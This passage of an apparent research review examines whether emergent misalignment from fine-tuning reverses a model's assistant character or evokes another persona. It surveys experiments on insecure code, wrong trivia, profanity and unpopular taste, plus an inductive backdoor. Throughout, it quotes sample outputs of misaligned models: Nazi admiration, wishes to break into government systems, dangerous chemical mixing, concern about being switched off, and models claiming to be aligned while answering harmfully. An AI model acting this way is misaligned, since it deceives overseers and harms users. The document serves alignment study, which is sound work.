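Another way to test the prediction is to add training in good character and see whether the model becomes easier to corrupt. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded a model for fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in realistic conversations that made up 5% of its reinforcement learning data. They then fine-tuned both this model and a version from before reinforcement learning on bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

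| Evaluation | Fall without the reinforcement learning | Fall with it |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became much worse at giving health advice, which is what the harmful data trained them to do. They differed mainly in how far the damage spread. On the three broader evaluations, scores fell by an average of 0.36 without the additional training and 0.10 with it.

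The comparison model skipped all of the reinforcement learning, including the 95% of the data that had nothing to do with the fifteen traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that a lot of reinforcement learning of any kind might have made the model harder to change. We therefore can't attribute the resistance to good character specifically. Still, the version with more assistant training was harder to corrupt, and the Waluigi effect predicts the opposite.

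A second experiment from the same paper has a better control and is closer to Nardo's original claim, which was about prompts. The comparison model received the same amount of reinforcement learning, but only on standard data. The researchers told both models to act as a bad medical adviser and averaged their scores over five health and mental-health evaluations. The standard model's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model with additional character training fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt asking for a good medical adviser raised both scores by about 0.09, so the character-trained model still responded to such prompts.

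Strengthening the good character made a prompt asking for the bad one work less well. The prompt should have worked better if, as in Lee and colleagues' theorem, this had also strengthened a hidden bad character. A defender of the Waluigi explanation could say that the bad character is still there and the model is only less likely to express it, but would then have to give up the claim that strengthening a character makes its opposite easier to elicit.

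Other studies found weaker protection. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger trained a small open model from OpenAI to follow a written set of rules, then rewarded it for breaking them. This character training slowed one of the two kinds of rule-breaking they tried but prevented neither. A version trained without the rule against harm resisted about as well, so the resistance didn't come from that rule. Severe emergent misalignment stayed near zero, even in the original model, so the study can't show whether character training raises or lowers it. But before giving harmful answers, the models usually reasoned that the rule didn't cover the request, an excuse that a character with reversed values wouldn't need.

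Khursheed and colleagues also cite an earlier 2026 paper by Khursheed, Sosis and Roger on making helpful-only models. In that paper, training a model only to stop refusing produced some emergent misalignment and an incoherent character, and adding character training reduced both. This is a more direct test than the rule-breaking experiments, and its result is also evidence against the Waluigi effect.

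Developers can also teach good character in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, by training the model on documents that describe its intended values. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that small amounts of conflicting data later in training can override what the model learned this way. A model could drop the intended motivation without adopting its opposite, so this finding doesn't show that the values are easy to reverse.

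*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes base models trained from scratch on different amounts of writing about AI. Removing such writing reduced misaligned behaviour, and adding synthetic text about well-behaved AIs reduced it much more. These results fit the other-character account better than Nardo's argument about rules and plots, because the models behaved more like the AIs described in their training text. If Nardo's argument applied here, more text about good AIs might have made bad ones easier to evoke.

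The models trained on data with the AI-related text removed could also test the defender's reply about base models. If that data contains little about AI assistants, the label "Assistant" shouldn't lead these models to a detailed helpful character. Fine-tuning them on insecure code under that label should then produce a small M, and a large M would count against the reply. But a small M wouldn't confirm the reply, because the filter also removes stories about treacherous AIs.

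### The two Terminators

In all the experiments with insecure code or bad advice, the training data was harmful. In the Terminator experiment, reported in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues instead trained a model on the goals of the good Terminator, who protects a boy called John Connor. When told the year was 1984, the model took on the goals of the evil Terminator, who tries to kill the boy's mother. This is the closest thing yet to a good character turning into its opposite.

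A backdoor is a trigger that switches a model to different behaviour. Planting one normally means training the model on examples of the trigger together with the bad behaviour. Here the model inferred both from its knowledge of the films, so the researchers call the backdoor "inductive".

This case fits Nardo's definition better than emergent misalignment does. After the model was trained on good goals, telling it that the year was 1984 produced murderous goals. The same information presumably wouldn't have that effect on an ordinary assistant, so the training had made the opposite goals easier to elicit.

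The choice of year is evidence that the model recalled a known villain, as the other-character account says. If it had reversed the good Terminator's values, we would not expect 1984 to work better than any other year. The model inferred the film series from the good goals and which robot to be from the date.

Another experiment in the same paper produced a similar change without any opposites. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying, for instance, that the United States had 38 states. In both experiments, the model seems to have inferred what kind of speaker would produce the training examples, then filled in that speaker's other traits from its earlier training data.

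The Terminator result does support a narrow form of Nardo's argument about heroes and villains. If a good character has a well-known evil counterpart, training a model to play the good one can make the evil one easier to elicit. An AI assistant might have such counterparts too, since fiction contains many helpful machines that turn on people. But their traits would come from those stories and wouldn't be the opposite of whatever a developer had taught the assistant.

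An invented hero would provide a cleaner test. Researchers could make up a robot guardian that appears in no existing text, give it arbitrary habits, such as always recommending the colour green, and train a model on its good goals. They could then try cues unrelated to any known story. If one of these cues made the model act as a murderous guardian that also refused to recommend green, the model couldn't have recalled that character from a film, and inversion would be the better explanation.

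## Second test: which values and habits flip

The traits most likely to distinguish an inverted assistant from an ordinary villain include competence, politics, taste and manners. No single study has measured all of these on one model, so any profile of them has to combine results from several models and kinds of training data, which makes it less reliable.

### Dishonesty and harm

Evans and his co-authors also gave the insecure-code model standard tests of honesty and ethics. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer with a misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Machiavelli is a set of text adventure games that measures how often the player acts unethically. The insecure-code model acted deceptively on several tasks, while the jailbroken copy of GPT-4o behaved better across a range of benchmarks.

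The misalignment therefore extends beyond the eight headline questions, but a reversed assistant and a villain would both lie and cheat, so these results don't distinguish between them. TruthfulQA is also ambiguous, since a false answer may come from a model that is misleading the user or from one that has become less able to answer correctly.

The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures harmful traits separately. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

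change = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model was deceptive in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards, the change would be 0.17 ÷ 0.40, or about 0.43. The table gives the average change over the 13 datasets for three of the models.

| Behaviour | Ministral 3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Making things up | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
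| Discrimination | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Abuse | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Dangerous content | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Hostility to humans | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

If fine-tuning reversed everything that safety training had taught in a single flip, these behaviours should rise together. They roughly did in Ministral, but in Gemma 4 almost only deception rose. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

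The deception results are awkward for the inversion account in another way. The original assistants were already deceptive in 46% to 70% of cases on this benchmark. If 50% is neutral, an assistant at 60% is slightly deceitful, and its opposite would be deceptive only 40% of the time. Deception instead rose in every model, though barely in one. A defender of inversion could fairly answer that 50% isn't neutral because the test encourages lying. The benchmark includes no base-model rates to use as the neutral point instead.

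Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, found similar unevenness in models trained on financial advice and on fiction. The rate of misaligned answers varied so much between types of question that Hao and Andrews doubted there was a consistent "evil persona". This counts against any explanation that relies on a single stable character, whether a villain or an inverted assistant.

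### Refusal

Jailbreaking made GPT-4o much more likely to comply with requests in StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests that a safe assistant should refuse, but didn't make its ordinary answers malicious. Training on insecure code made some of its ordinary answers malicious, but the model still refused most harmful requests. A single switch for everything that safety training taught could not produce both results, so refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary questions without malice must be at least partly separate in the model.

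However, a model can refuse most dangerous requests even if some of its answers come from a fully inverted character. Suppose this character writes 20% of the answers and complies with every dangerous request, while the unchanged assistant writes the rest and refuses them all. The model would still refuse 80% of dangerous requests. Continued refusals are therefore strong evidence against full inversion only if the model complies with dangerous requests much less often than it gives misaligned answers to other questions.

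In the open models, overall refusal rates moved by between 6 points down and 4 points up on average, even where misaligned behaviour rose a great deal. These rates cover all the test questions, so they can hide larger changes on the dangerous ones, and Ministral did produce much more dangerous content. But help with weapons of mass destruction rose least, or close to least, in every model. Developers presumably train assistants especially hard to refuse such requests, and under full inversion the most strongly trained traits should reverse the most, so this help should have risen more than other misaligned behaviour.

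Inversion has at least three possible defenses here. The first is that refusing is unhelpful, so the opposite of a helpful assistant would also refuse a request for napalm. But that character would refuse to recommend a film too, and there is no sign of this in the overall refusal rates.

Another defence is that refusal is a separate habit, which moral inversion doesn't change. This fits the jailbreaking result, but it abandons the claim that made the idea appealing, that one small change could reverse everything. It also doesn't explain why a model aimed at causing harm would refuse to hand over the napalm recipe.

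The most plausible defence of inversion is that a request for napalm resembles the examples from refusal training so closely that it brings back the ordinary assistant. Refusal would then be compatible with both an inverted assistant and a villain, so it would no longer help us choose between them.

### What a real sign flip did

OpenAI once reversed a model's training signal by accident. *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 from Human Preferences* (2019) describes training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people rated highly. A coding mistake reversed the reward but still kept the model close to natural English. The raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write fluent text of that kind. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it finished.

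A standard formula shows what such a flip does. When training rewards answers with high scores and penalises distance from the starting model, the ideal result is

P(answer) ∝ P₀(answer) × e^(r/β)

where P₀ is the starting model's probability, r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. A sign flip replaces r with −r. Suppose that the starting model refuses a dangerous request half the time and normal training raises this to 99%. Training has multiplied the odds of refusal by 99. With the sign flipped, it would divide them by 99, and the model would refuse only 1% of the time. Habits that normal training left alone would stay as they were.

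A literal flip would therefore most strongly reverse the behaviors that the ratings had changed most, and refusal should be among the first to disappear. But the insecure-code model kept refusing. Its training also didn't reverse any ratings, since it only imitated examples of bad code. The GPT-2 case shows that a model can learn the opposite of what its raters wanted, but only when the training signal rewards the opposite.

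### Competence

If the assistant were fully inverted, a clever one should become stupid. Costa and Vicente tested this with MMLU on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models trained on insecure code, asking each of 228 questions ten times. None of the four models showed a statistically detectable drop in accuracy. GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models scored about 2.3 points lower, which could be chance, and the other Qwen model improved.

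These results are far from a reversal. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. A model that had reversed its knowledge would avoid the right answer and score below 25%.

Costa and Vicente also tested whether GPT-4o could still follow a simple instruction. They gave it a shuffled table that matched letters to numbers and asked for the number beside one letter. The original, secure-code and insecure-code versions each got all 300 answers right. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, six of the eight open models stayed within 1.7 points of their original average on tests of science, arithmetic and instruction following. Ministral lost 6.7 points and the smallest Gemma model lost 5.9.

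Coherence fell more than knowledge did. The share of coherent answers fell by up to 27 points in the open models, and Evans and his co-authors found that their Qwen model lost more coherence than GPT-4o. A reader who ran that Qwen model got a plan for ruling the world that banned phones, guns, houses and food, and ended with the ruler floating alone in an empty universe. This looks more like ordinary damage from fine-tuning, which harmless data can also cause, than a competent villain's plan or a careful reversal of a good one.

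Full inversion fails on competence. Moral inversion survives, because it treats competence as a skill rather than a value.

### Moral judgements

The best evidence for a reversal of values comes from Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, and separately on the insecure code. The models then rated each of 36 statements about morality from 1 to 5 for how well it described their opinion. The statements cover six areas that psychologists call moral foundations, including proportionality, the idea that people should get what they deserve.

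The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −0.5 to +0.5. Negative scores are on the side the original models favoured when describing their own morals, and positive scores on the opposite side. The table gives the results for the full-size model. The last row uses the slope from the worked example with ChatGPT's traits, where −1 means a complete reversal.

| Moral foundation | Original GPT-4.1 | After wrong trivia | After insecure code |
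|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.50 | +0.25 | −0.47 |
| Proportionality | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.42 |
| Authority | −0.31 | +0.24 | −0.41 |
| Loyalty | −0.11 | +0.13 | −0.46 |
| Equality | +0.23 | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| Purity | +0.23 | −0.23 | −0.29 |
| Slope | | −0.73 | +0.67 |

After the model was trained on wrong trivia, all six scores changed sign. A straight line with a slope of −0.73 accounts for about 87% of the squared scores, compared with 42% for the invented villain in the earlier example. On care, the original model always gave the most caring answer, while the trivia-trained model averaged the equivalent of about 2 out of 5.

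Vaugrante and colleagues describe a pattern of inversion but except equality and purity, because the original model's ratings on those two foundations had contradicted its description of itself. The exception doesn't affect the slope, which stays the same whichever side of a foundation counts as positive. The trivia-trained model took the opposite side from the original on those two foundations too.

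A simpler explanation is that a model trained to give wrong answers to trivia may give wrong answers to everything, including questions about its morals. For example, if its usual answer is 5, it may answer 2. The researchers also asked the models to choose between a harmless and a harmful course of action. The original models never chose the harmful one. The trivia-trained models chose it 92% of the time, as would be expected of models trained to give wrong answers when there are only two options. The insecure-code models chose it 19% of the time.

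Having the model rate plain factual statements on the same scale could tell these explanations apart. A model that has reversed only its values should still agree that Paris is in France, while one that has learned to be wrong should disagree.

The smaller versions of GPT-4.1 fit inversion less well than the full-size model, which was the only one to reverse on all six foundations. After training on the wrong trivia, the smaller models' scores on all six were between +0.04 and +0.19, whatever they had been before. These models may have given nearly every statement a similar rating without much regard for its content.

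Training on insecure code, the data behind the original discovery of emergent misalignment, produced no such reversal. The full-size model scored negative on every foundation, including the two where the original model scored positive. A habit of agreeing strongly with most statements could explain this, and would match the extreme ratings that Costa and Vicente found in GPT-4o. Their insecure-code model also answered too inconsistently for a stable villain or a stable inverse. For 109 of 3,000 combinations of role and moral question, its highest and lowest ratings were at least four points apart on a scale from 0 to 5. Gaps that large appeared for only two combinations after secure-code training and for none in the original model.

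Learning to be wrong may still change how a model behaves elsewhere. On prompts that invited insults, stereotypes or illegal advice, the trivia-trained models averaged 0.71 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.39 for the insecure-code models and 0.07 for the originals. Vaugrante and colleagues kept only the worst of ten answers to each prompt, so these figures overstate how often the models were harmful. If one answer in 20 were harmful, the worst of ten would be harmful about 40% of the time. The difference between the groups is still large. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) argues more broadly that training a model against its own beliefs can cause misalignment, and builds on an earlier finding that training on maths problems with invalid solutions makes a model more inclined to evil.

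### Politics

Politics should be a good test, because assistants usually lean left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) concludes from many studies that most leading models lean left, although it criticises the methods of many of those studies. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) places larger instruction-tuned models mostly in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a questionnaire with one axis for economics and another for social freedom. Full inversion would move them to the right-authoritarian quarter. One commenter on the original announcement proposed checking whether the model's leaning on politically sensitive topics had reversed.

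Nobody appears to have given a political questionnaire to an emergently misaligned model, so we have only examples of what such models say. The insecure-code model expressed admiration for Nazis and called women inferior. *Alignment Pretraining* quotes a model that was trained on risky financial advice and recommended "absolute censorship" to limit cultural and political diversity.

These answers fit the authoritarian half of the prediction, but they also fit a stock villain, since tyrants in fiction censor people too. Answers on economics would be more informative, because villains have no typical position on the minimum wage. If misaligned models reliably moved to the right on economics, and moved further when the original assistant leaned further left, a stock villain would not explain the pattern well. The only economic answers available come from a model trained to swear, described below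 under manners, and they moved further left.

### Attitudes to AI power

Evans and his co-authors asked their Qwen model whether AI should help humanity or take over humanity, and tracked the probability of the second answer during training. If the original model almost always chooses to help, losing its earlier training could raise that probability towards 50%, but a reversal should raise it well past that. But rogue AIs are so common in fiction that a high probability couldn't show whether the model was a reversed assistant or was imitating one of those characters.

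The type of power-seeking is more revealing. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites a finding from OpenAI's researchers that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice recommended harmful things directly. If both were reversals of the same assistant, they should behave more alike. The difference makes sense if each dataset suggests a different person, such as a hacker or a dangerous quack. It could also mean that each model combines a reversed assistant with habits learned directly from its data.

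### Taste

Misaligned models can differ from ordinary assistants in taste as well as in moral values. Woodruff's *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that models trained on medical disinformation, lies or reward hacking tended to prefer art, music and atmospheres that most people dislike. They were also far more willing than ordinary assistants to express any preference.

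Woodruff then tried the reverse, using training data in which the assistant answered open questions about taste with unpopular preferences. None of the answers harmed or disobeyed the user. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave misaligned answers to the original evaluation questions 15.9% of the time. Training on popular tastes, in the same contexts and with the same force, produced notably less misalignment. The pattern also appeared in an open Qwen model.

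Taste and morals seem to change together in both directions, which is some of the best evidence for a broad inversion. We would expect this if post-training has linked all of the assistant's approved qualities. Moral inversion alone wouldn't predict the change in taste.

A troll would also praise bad music and then say something shocking. One commenter compared the model to a person who names an embarrassing favourite band with a smirk, and proposed training on the same preferences expressed sheepishly, as an honest person with odd tastes might express them but a troll wouldn't. Woodruff had already tried mild preferences with longer explanations, and these still caused misalignment. This result somewhat weakens the comparison with a troll, though explaining a preference calmly is different from being embarrassed by it.

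The same commenter suggested setting the conversation on a doom metal forum, where liking funeral doom is normal and praising Taylor Swift is provocative. Praising Taylor Swift there should cause more misalignment if the model has learned to be provocative, while liking funeral doom should cause more if the model has learned to prefer whatever is unpopular with people in general.

Another commenter asked whether the fine-tuned model had become evil or just favored unpopular ideas. Many "misaligned" answers fit either description, since flat Earth theory and selling fake handbags are both unpopular. To distinguish the two, the commenter looked for advice that is popular but bad, and Claude suggested "follow your passion" as a career plan. An evil model should give this advice, while a model that favors unpopular ideas should advise against it. Nobody in the discussion reported running this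 test on a fine-tuned model.

Until someone does, unpopular taste can be said to bring harmful answers with it, but not a complete set of reversed morals.

### Manners

Assistants avoid swearing so consistently that the models in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (2025) wouldn't swear even when asked to imitate a sailor or a drill sergeant, unless the prompt explicitly asked for swearing. Swearing is a useful test because post-training strongly discourages it, yet it needn't harm anyone.

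The experimenter took accurate answers about Wikipedia topics and had another model rewrite them with frequent profanity, while keeping the facts and avoiding hostility to the reader. The experimenter then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the roughly 2,000 answers left after filtering, and trained a control model on the original, polite answers.

The automatic judge rated many of the swearing model's answers as misaligned, but it was biased against bad language even when instructed to ignore it. In one answer that got a very low score, the model only asked whether the user was about to switch it off. The experimenter read the 75 worst-rated answers and found 10 that were clearly malicious and two that were selfish but not malicious. The control model gave no malicious answers.

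Most of the other answers were crude but harmless. When asked for a wish, the model gave answers that included a body to experience the world, conversations about *Breaking Bad*, and the FBI's files on The Doors. In one case it declined to make a wish in case the consequences were terrible. When a user was bored, it swore at them and then offered to help. As ruler of the world, it proposed a global minimum wage, a near-total ban on fossil fuels and extreme redistribution of wealth, and justified these policies by their benefits to people.

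This model mostly resembled a person who swears a lot, as the experimenter concluded. If reversing one of the assistant's strongest habits also reversed its values, the model should have been malicious. Its malicious answers also fit the experimenter's description. One asked the user to track down a woman who had left the speaker, which sounds more like an unpleasant man than a cartoon villain. This is good evidence for the other-character account, though it comes from one small model and mainly one reader's judgement.

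Bostock, in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025), used even more trivial training data. He had Claude write 200 correct, harmless answers about excrement, such as "Dog poo" when asked what someone might find on a pavement. He then trained GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on these answers. It gave rare but clearly harmful replies to the original questions. In one it wrote that it wished to break into government computers, and in another it suggested combining cleaning products found at home. A control model trained on normal answers to the same training questions gave harmful replies less often.

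The comparison isn't quite fair, because the scatological data was initially harder for the model to predict. Its loss, which measures prediction error, started at about 6, against 3 for the control. If these are averages per token, they correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 400 and 1 in 20. Both losses fell to about 1, so the model trained on scatological data had to change more. One reader rewrote the answers in mystical language, in which excrement and the person walking past it are the same awareness. The loss on that data started at about 7, but training on it caused less misalignment, so difficulty of prediction can't be the whole explanation.

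Evans commented that fine-tuning on harmless data can produce misaligned answers to these questions 1% to 2% of the time. The effect of the scatological data is small enough that this baseline matters when interpreting it.

Readers disagreed about what the model had become. One thought the strange examples ruled out a normally functioning assistant, so the model had moved to the nearest alternative, the "evil version of ChatGPT" that people enjoy producing with jailbreaks. Another thought it had become a more chaotic character, because people who say "dog poo" when asked about pavements are more likely than average to misbehave in other ways. The first commenter traced the evil ChatGPT to examples that people share online, so it is also a character from the training text, even though it sounds like an inverted assistant.

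Training on unpopular taste produced many harmful answers, while training on bad manners produced few (profanity) or very few (toilet humour). The rates aren't directly comparable because the experiments used different models, and GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.1 8B are much smaller than GPT-4.1. The content of the answers is more informative. If training had caused a general reversal, it should have produced the same inverted assistant each time, but the politics, wishes and vices of the model trained on profanity fit a recognisable kind of person who isn't the opposite of an assistant.

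### The combined profile

In the table, "flipped" means a trait moved past neutral to the other side, and "weakened" means the good behaviour became less common or less reliable.

| Trait | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moral ratings | Flipped after wrong trivia, not after insecure code | Full-size GPT-4.1. The model may simply have learned to answer wrongly |
| Preference for harmless options | Flipped after wrong trivia, weakened after insecure code | GPT-4.1 models chose the harmful option 92% and 19% of the time |
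| Popular taste | Apparently flipped | Woodruff's comparison of misaligned models with GPT-4.1 |
| Harmless answers to ordinary questions | Weakened | GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 20% of the headline questions |
| Honesty | Weakened | Deception rose in all eight open models, though barely in one |
| Goodwill towards humans | Weakened | Hostility rose in most of the open models |
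| Coherence | Weakened | The share of coherent answers fell by up to 27 points in open models |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | Mostly unchanged after insecure code | GPT-4o on StrongREJECT. Some open models trained on other data became less safe |
| Knowledge | Mostly unchanged | No detectable loss in four large models trained on insecure code |
| Simple instruction following | Unchanged | GPT-4o trained on insecure code got 300 out of 300 lookups right |
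| Political leaning | Unmeasured | Isolated authoritarian answers only |
| Politeness in ordinary conversation | Unmeasured | Tests covered abuse, which is a different matter from everyday rudeness |
| Arbitrary trained habits | Unmeasured | Nobody appears to have run Mowshowitz's "Shibboleth" test |

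## Third test: who the model says it is

A model's traits are only indirect evidence of its character, so researchers have also asked models who they are. An inverted assistant might describe itself as an evil AI assistant, while a villain or a troll might use another name or speak as a human. A model that had only become incoherent might give a different answer each time.

### Names in the chain of thought

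OpenAI's researchers read o3-mini's chain of thought (its written reasoning) before and after they rewarded the model for insecure code or bad advice. The original model often reminded itself that it was answering as ChatGPT. After the training, it occasionally "misremembers" its role, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). A helpful-only version that had learned to write insecure code referred to a "bad boy persona". *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also lists "AntiGPT", "DAN" and an "edgy persona".

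Of these, only AntiGPT is explicitly the opposite of ChatGPT. "Bad boy" and "edgy" describe a manner that would suit a troll, and DAN comes from a famous jailbreak prompt that the model had probably read about. AntiGPT may also be based on a familiar character from the training text, since some users in the public chat logs that the researchers searched had asked an assistant for the opposite of its own answer. We therefore can't tell from the name alone how the model arrived at it.

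To measure how often this happened, the researchers had another copy of o3-mini judge whether each chain of thought mentioned any persona other than ChatGPT. Models rewarded for bad advice mentioned one on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for good advice. But this measure counts AntiGPT together with every other persona. A separate count for each name would be more useful, because the inversion account predicts that AntiGPT, or something like it, will be the most common.

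### Answers to "Who are you?"

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and ByteDance's open model Seed-OSS-36B "Who are you?" 100 times each. Each version was fine-tuned on insecure code, unpopular tastes, risky financial advice or bad medical advice. The study counted the answers that named the right model or company, and grouped answers with similar wording. An intact assistant should name itself nearly every time, and its answers should form very few groups.

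Most of the fine-tuned models often failed to name themselves and gave many different answers, in some cases dozens. Tagade and colleagues conclude that this training destabilises the assistant's character without replacing it with a coherent bad one. This counts against a simple inversion, because an inverted assistant should still identify itself as an assistant. It is weaker evidence against a troll, who might deliberately give a new name every time. The comparison covered only datasets that cause misalignment, so some of the inconsistency might come from fine-tuning in general.

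GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception. In ordinary conversation, it still correctly and consistently identified itself as the usual assistant. Its answers became unstable only when the researchers told it to respond in a Python string, a format that resembles its training data. Moral inversion predicts a stable identity in ordinary conversation, but so does the simpler explanation that most of the model's ordinary answers still come from the unchanged assistant.

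The researchers also showed each model two summaries of a news article, one by the model and one by Claude, and asked which was its own. Accuracy fell to about 50%, the rate for guessing, in every case but one. This time, it also fell for GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code. The task could depend on recognising a writing style, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost its character.

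Experiments that deliberately change the model's identity give stronger evidence that identity matters. Training GPT-4.1 to recognise its own summaries before training it on unpopular tastes reduced all four of the study's measures of misalignment. Training it first on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions instead improved some measures but worsened others. In the open models, training first on the summaries with randomly assigned labels made the later misalignment worse. When the harmless training came after the training on unpopular tastes, all four kinds cut GPT-4.1's average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, so self-recognition training was not unusually effective at repairing the model.

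### Models that call themselves misaligned, and models that don't

Weckauff and colleagues tested whether a model's description of itself matches its behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct separately on six harmful datasets: insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice, dangerous advice on extreme sports, and harmful data on law and on security. Each model answered 350 questions on subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous activities. GPT-4o mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the researchers counted those above 3 as harmful.

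In the main test of identity, each model read descriptions of two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, and chose the one it resembled more. The researchers used 150 pairs of descriptions, asked about each pair ten times and recorded the majority answer. They later repeated the test with Llama 3.1 70B.

| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries (Qwen) | Chose the misaligned description (Qwen) | Chose the misaligned description (Llama) |
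|---|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | 87–93% | 96–100% | 95% |
| Extreme sports | 87–93% | 96–100% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 1% |
| Security | 97% | 0% | 10% |
| Legal | 92% | 0% | 14% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the finance, sports and medical models "coherent-persona" models because their self-descriptions match their behaviour. They call the code, security and legal models "inverted-persona" models because they give harmful answers but identify as aligned. "Inverted" refers to this contradiction, not to reversed values.

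The finance, sports and medical models are a problem for the inversion account. Assistants are honest, so an assistant with all its moral traits reversed should lie about being misaligned. These models openly describe themselves as misaligned, more like boastful villains. A defender of inversion could reply that only the assistant's concern for people has reversed, not its honesty, but the argument about signs gives no reason to expect that partial reversal over any other.

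The code, security and legal models behave as a lying inverted assistant would, but a lying saboteur would give the same answers, and so would a model whose training had changed how it treats people but not how it describes itself. In a separate test, these models rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen, so their self-descriptions had changed somewhat. This makes a consistent lie less likely, since a consistent liar would have no reason to rate itself as more misaligned than the original Qwen did.

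The split between datasets is also hard to explain by inversion alone. All six models started as the same assistant, so if each had become that assistant's opposite, they should all describe themselves the same way. Weckauff and colleagues don't know which property of the data causes the difference. They also used only one random seed, but the similar results with Llama make it unlikely that the split is an accident of one training run.

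In another task, each model saw one of its own answers beside an alternative that the original Qwen had written to take the opposite position, and chose the one it would be more likely to produce. The finance model picked its own answer in 99% of the cases where that answer was clearly harmful. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was clearly harmful.

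A simple preference for harmless answers also explains the model's apparent failure to recognise its own bad behaviour. The alternative always took the opposite position, so rejecting a harmful answer meant choosing a harmless one. The insecure-code model therefore chose the harmless text 97% of the time when it had written that text and 86% of the time when it hadn't. The task mostly measures which kind of answer a model tends to claim, whether or not it wrote it. That is useful to know, but the two descriptions had already measured nearly the same thing.

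The models were also poor at predicting how harmful a judge would find their answers. All six predicted scores that were too high for their harmless answers and too low for their harmful ones, and seeing the answer first helped only a little. A model that always guessed 3 would make the same errors, so this task provides little evidence about character. It also didn't distinguish the two groups of models.

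A model's self-description can change while its behaviour stays about the same. In a further experiment, Weckauff and colleagues first trained the model to claim it was conscious, then trained it on bad advice. It rated itself as more misaligned than a model trained only on the bad advice, but gave harmful answers about as often.

A preliminary look at the models' internal activity may help explain how a model's self-description can contradict its behaviour. The direction that distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones was nearly unrelated to the direction that distinguished bad self-ratings from good ones. But this was true of all six models, including those whose self-descriptions matched their behaviour, so it doesn't explain why the contradiction appeared in only three.

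### Self-assessment before and after realignment

Vaugrante and colleagues trained the three sizes of GPT-4.1 on harmful data, either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code. They then trained the same models further on correct answers to the same questions or on secure code. At each stage, the models rated themselves on six scales, each running between two opposites. The scales covered alignment, goodness, harm, helpfulness, honesty, and whether people would trust or fear them.

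The models did this in four ways. They chose one of the two words, gave a number, answered on a rating scale, or replied to an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for one of the words. The researchers converted the results to a scale from 0 (good) to 1 (bad) and averaged them. Across the six pairs and both kinds of training, the average was 0.04 for the original models, 0.53 after harmful training and 0.19 after realignment.

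The next table compares self-rated harmfulness with two other measures on the same scale. The figures for harmful answers again count only the worst of ten answers to each prompt.

| Measure | Original | Wrong trivia | Then correct trivia | Insecure code | Then secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Choice of harmful options | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
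| Self-rated harmfulness | Near 0 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that the models are aware of their own behaviour. Across 15 models, harmful answers and self-ratings had a strong rank correlation (0.79), but it depends partly on including the original models, which scored well on every measure.

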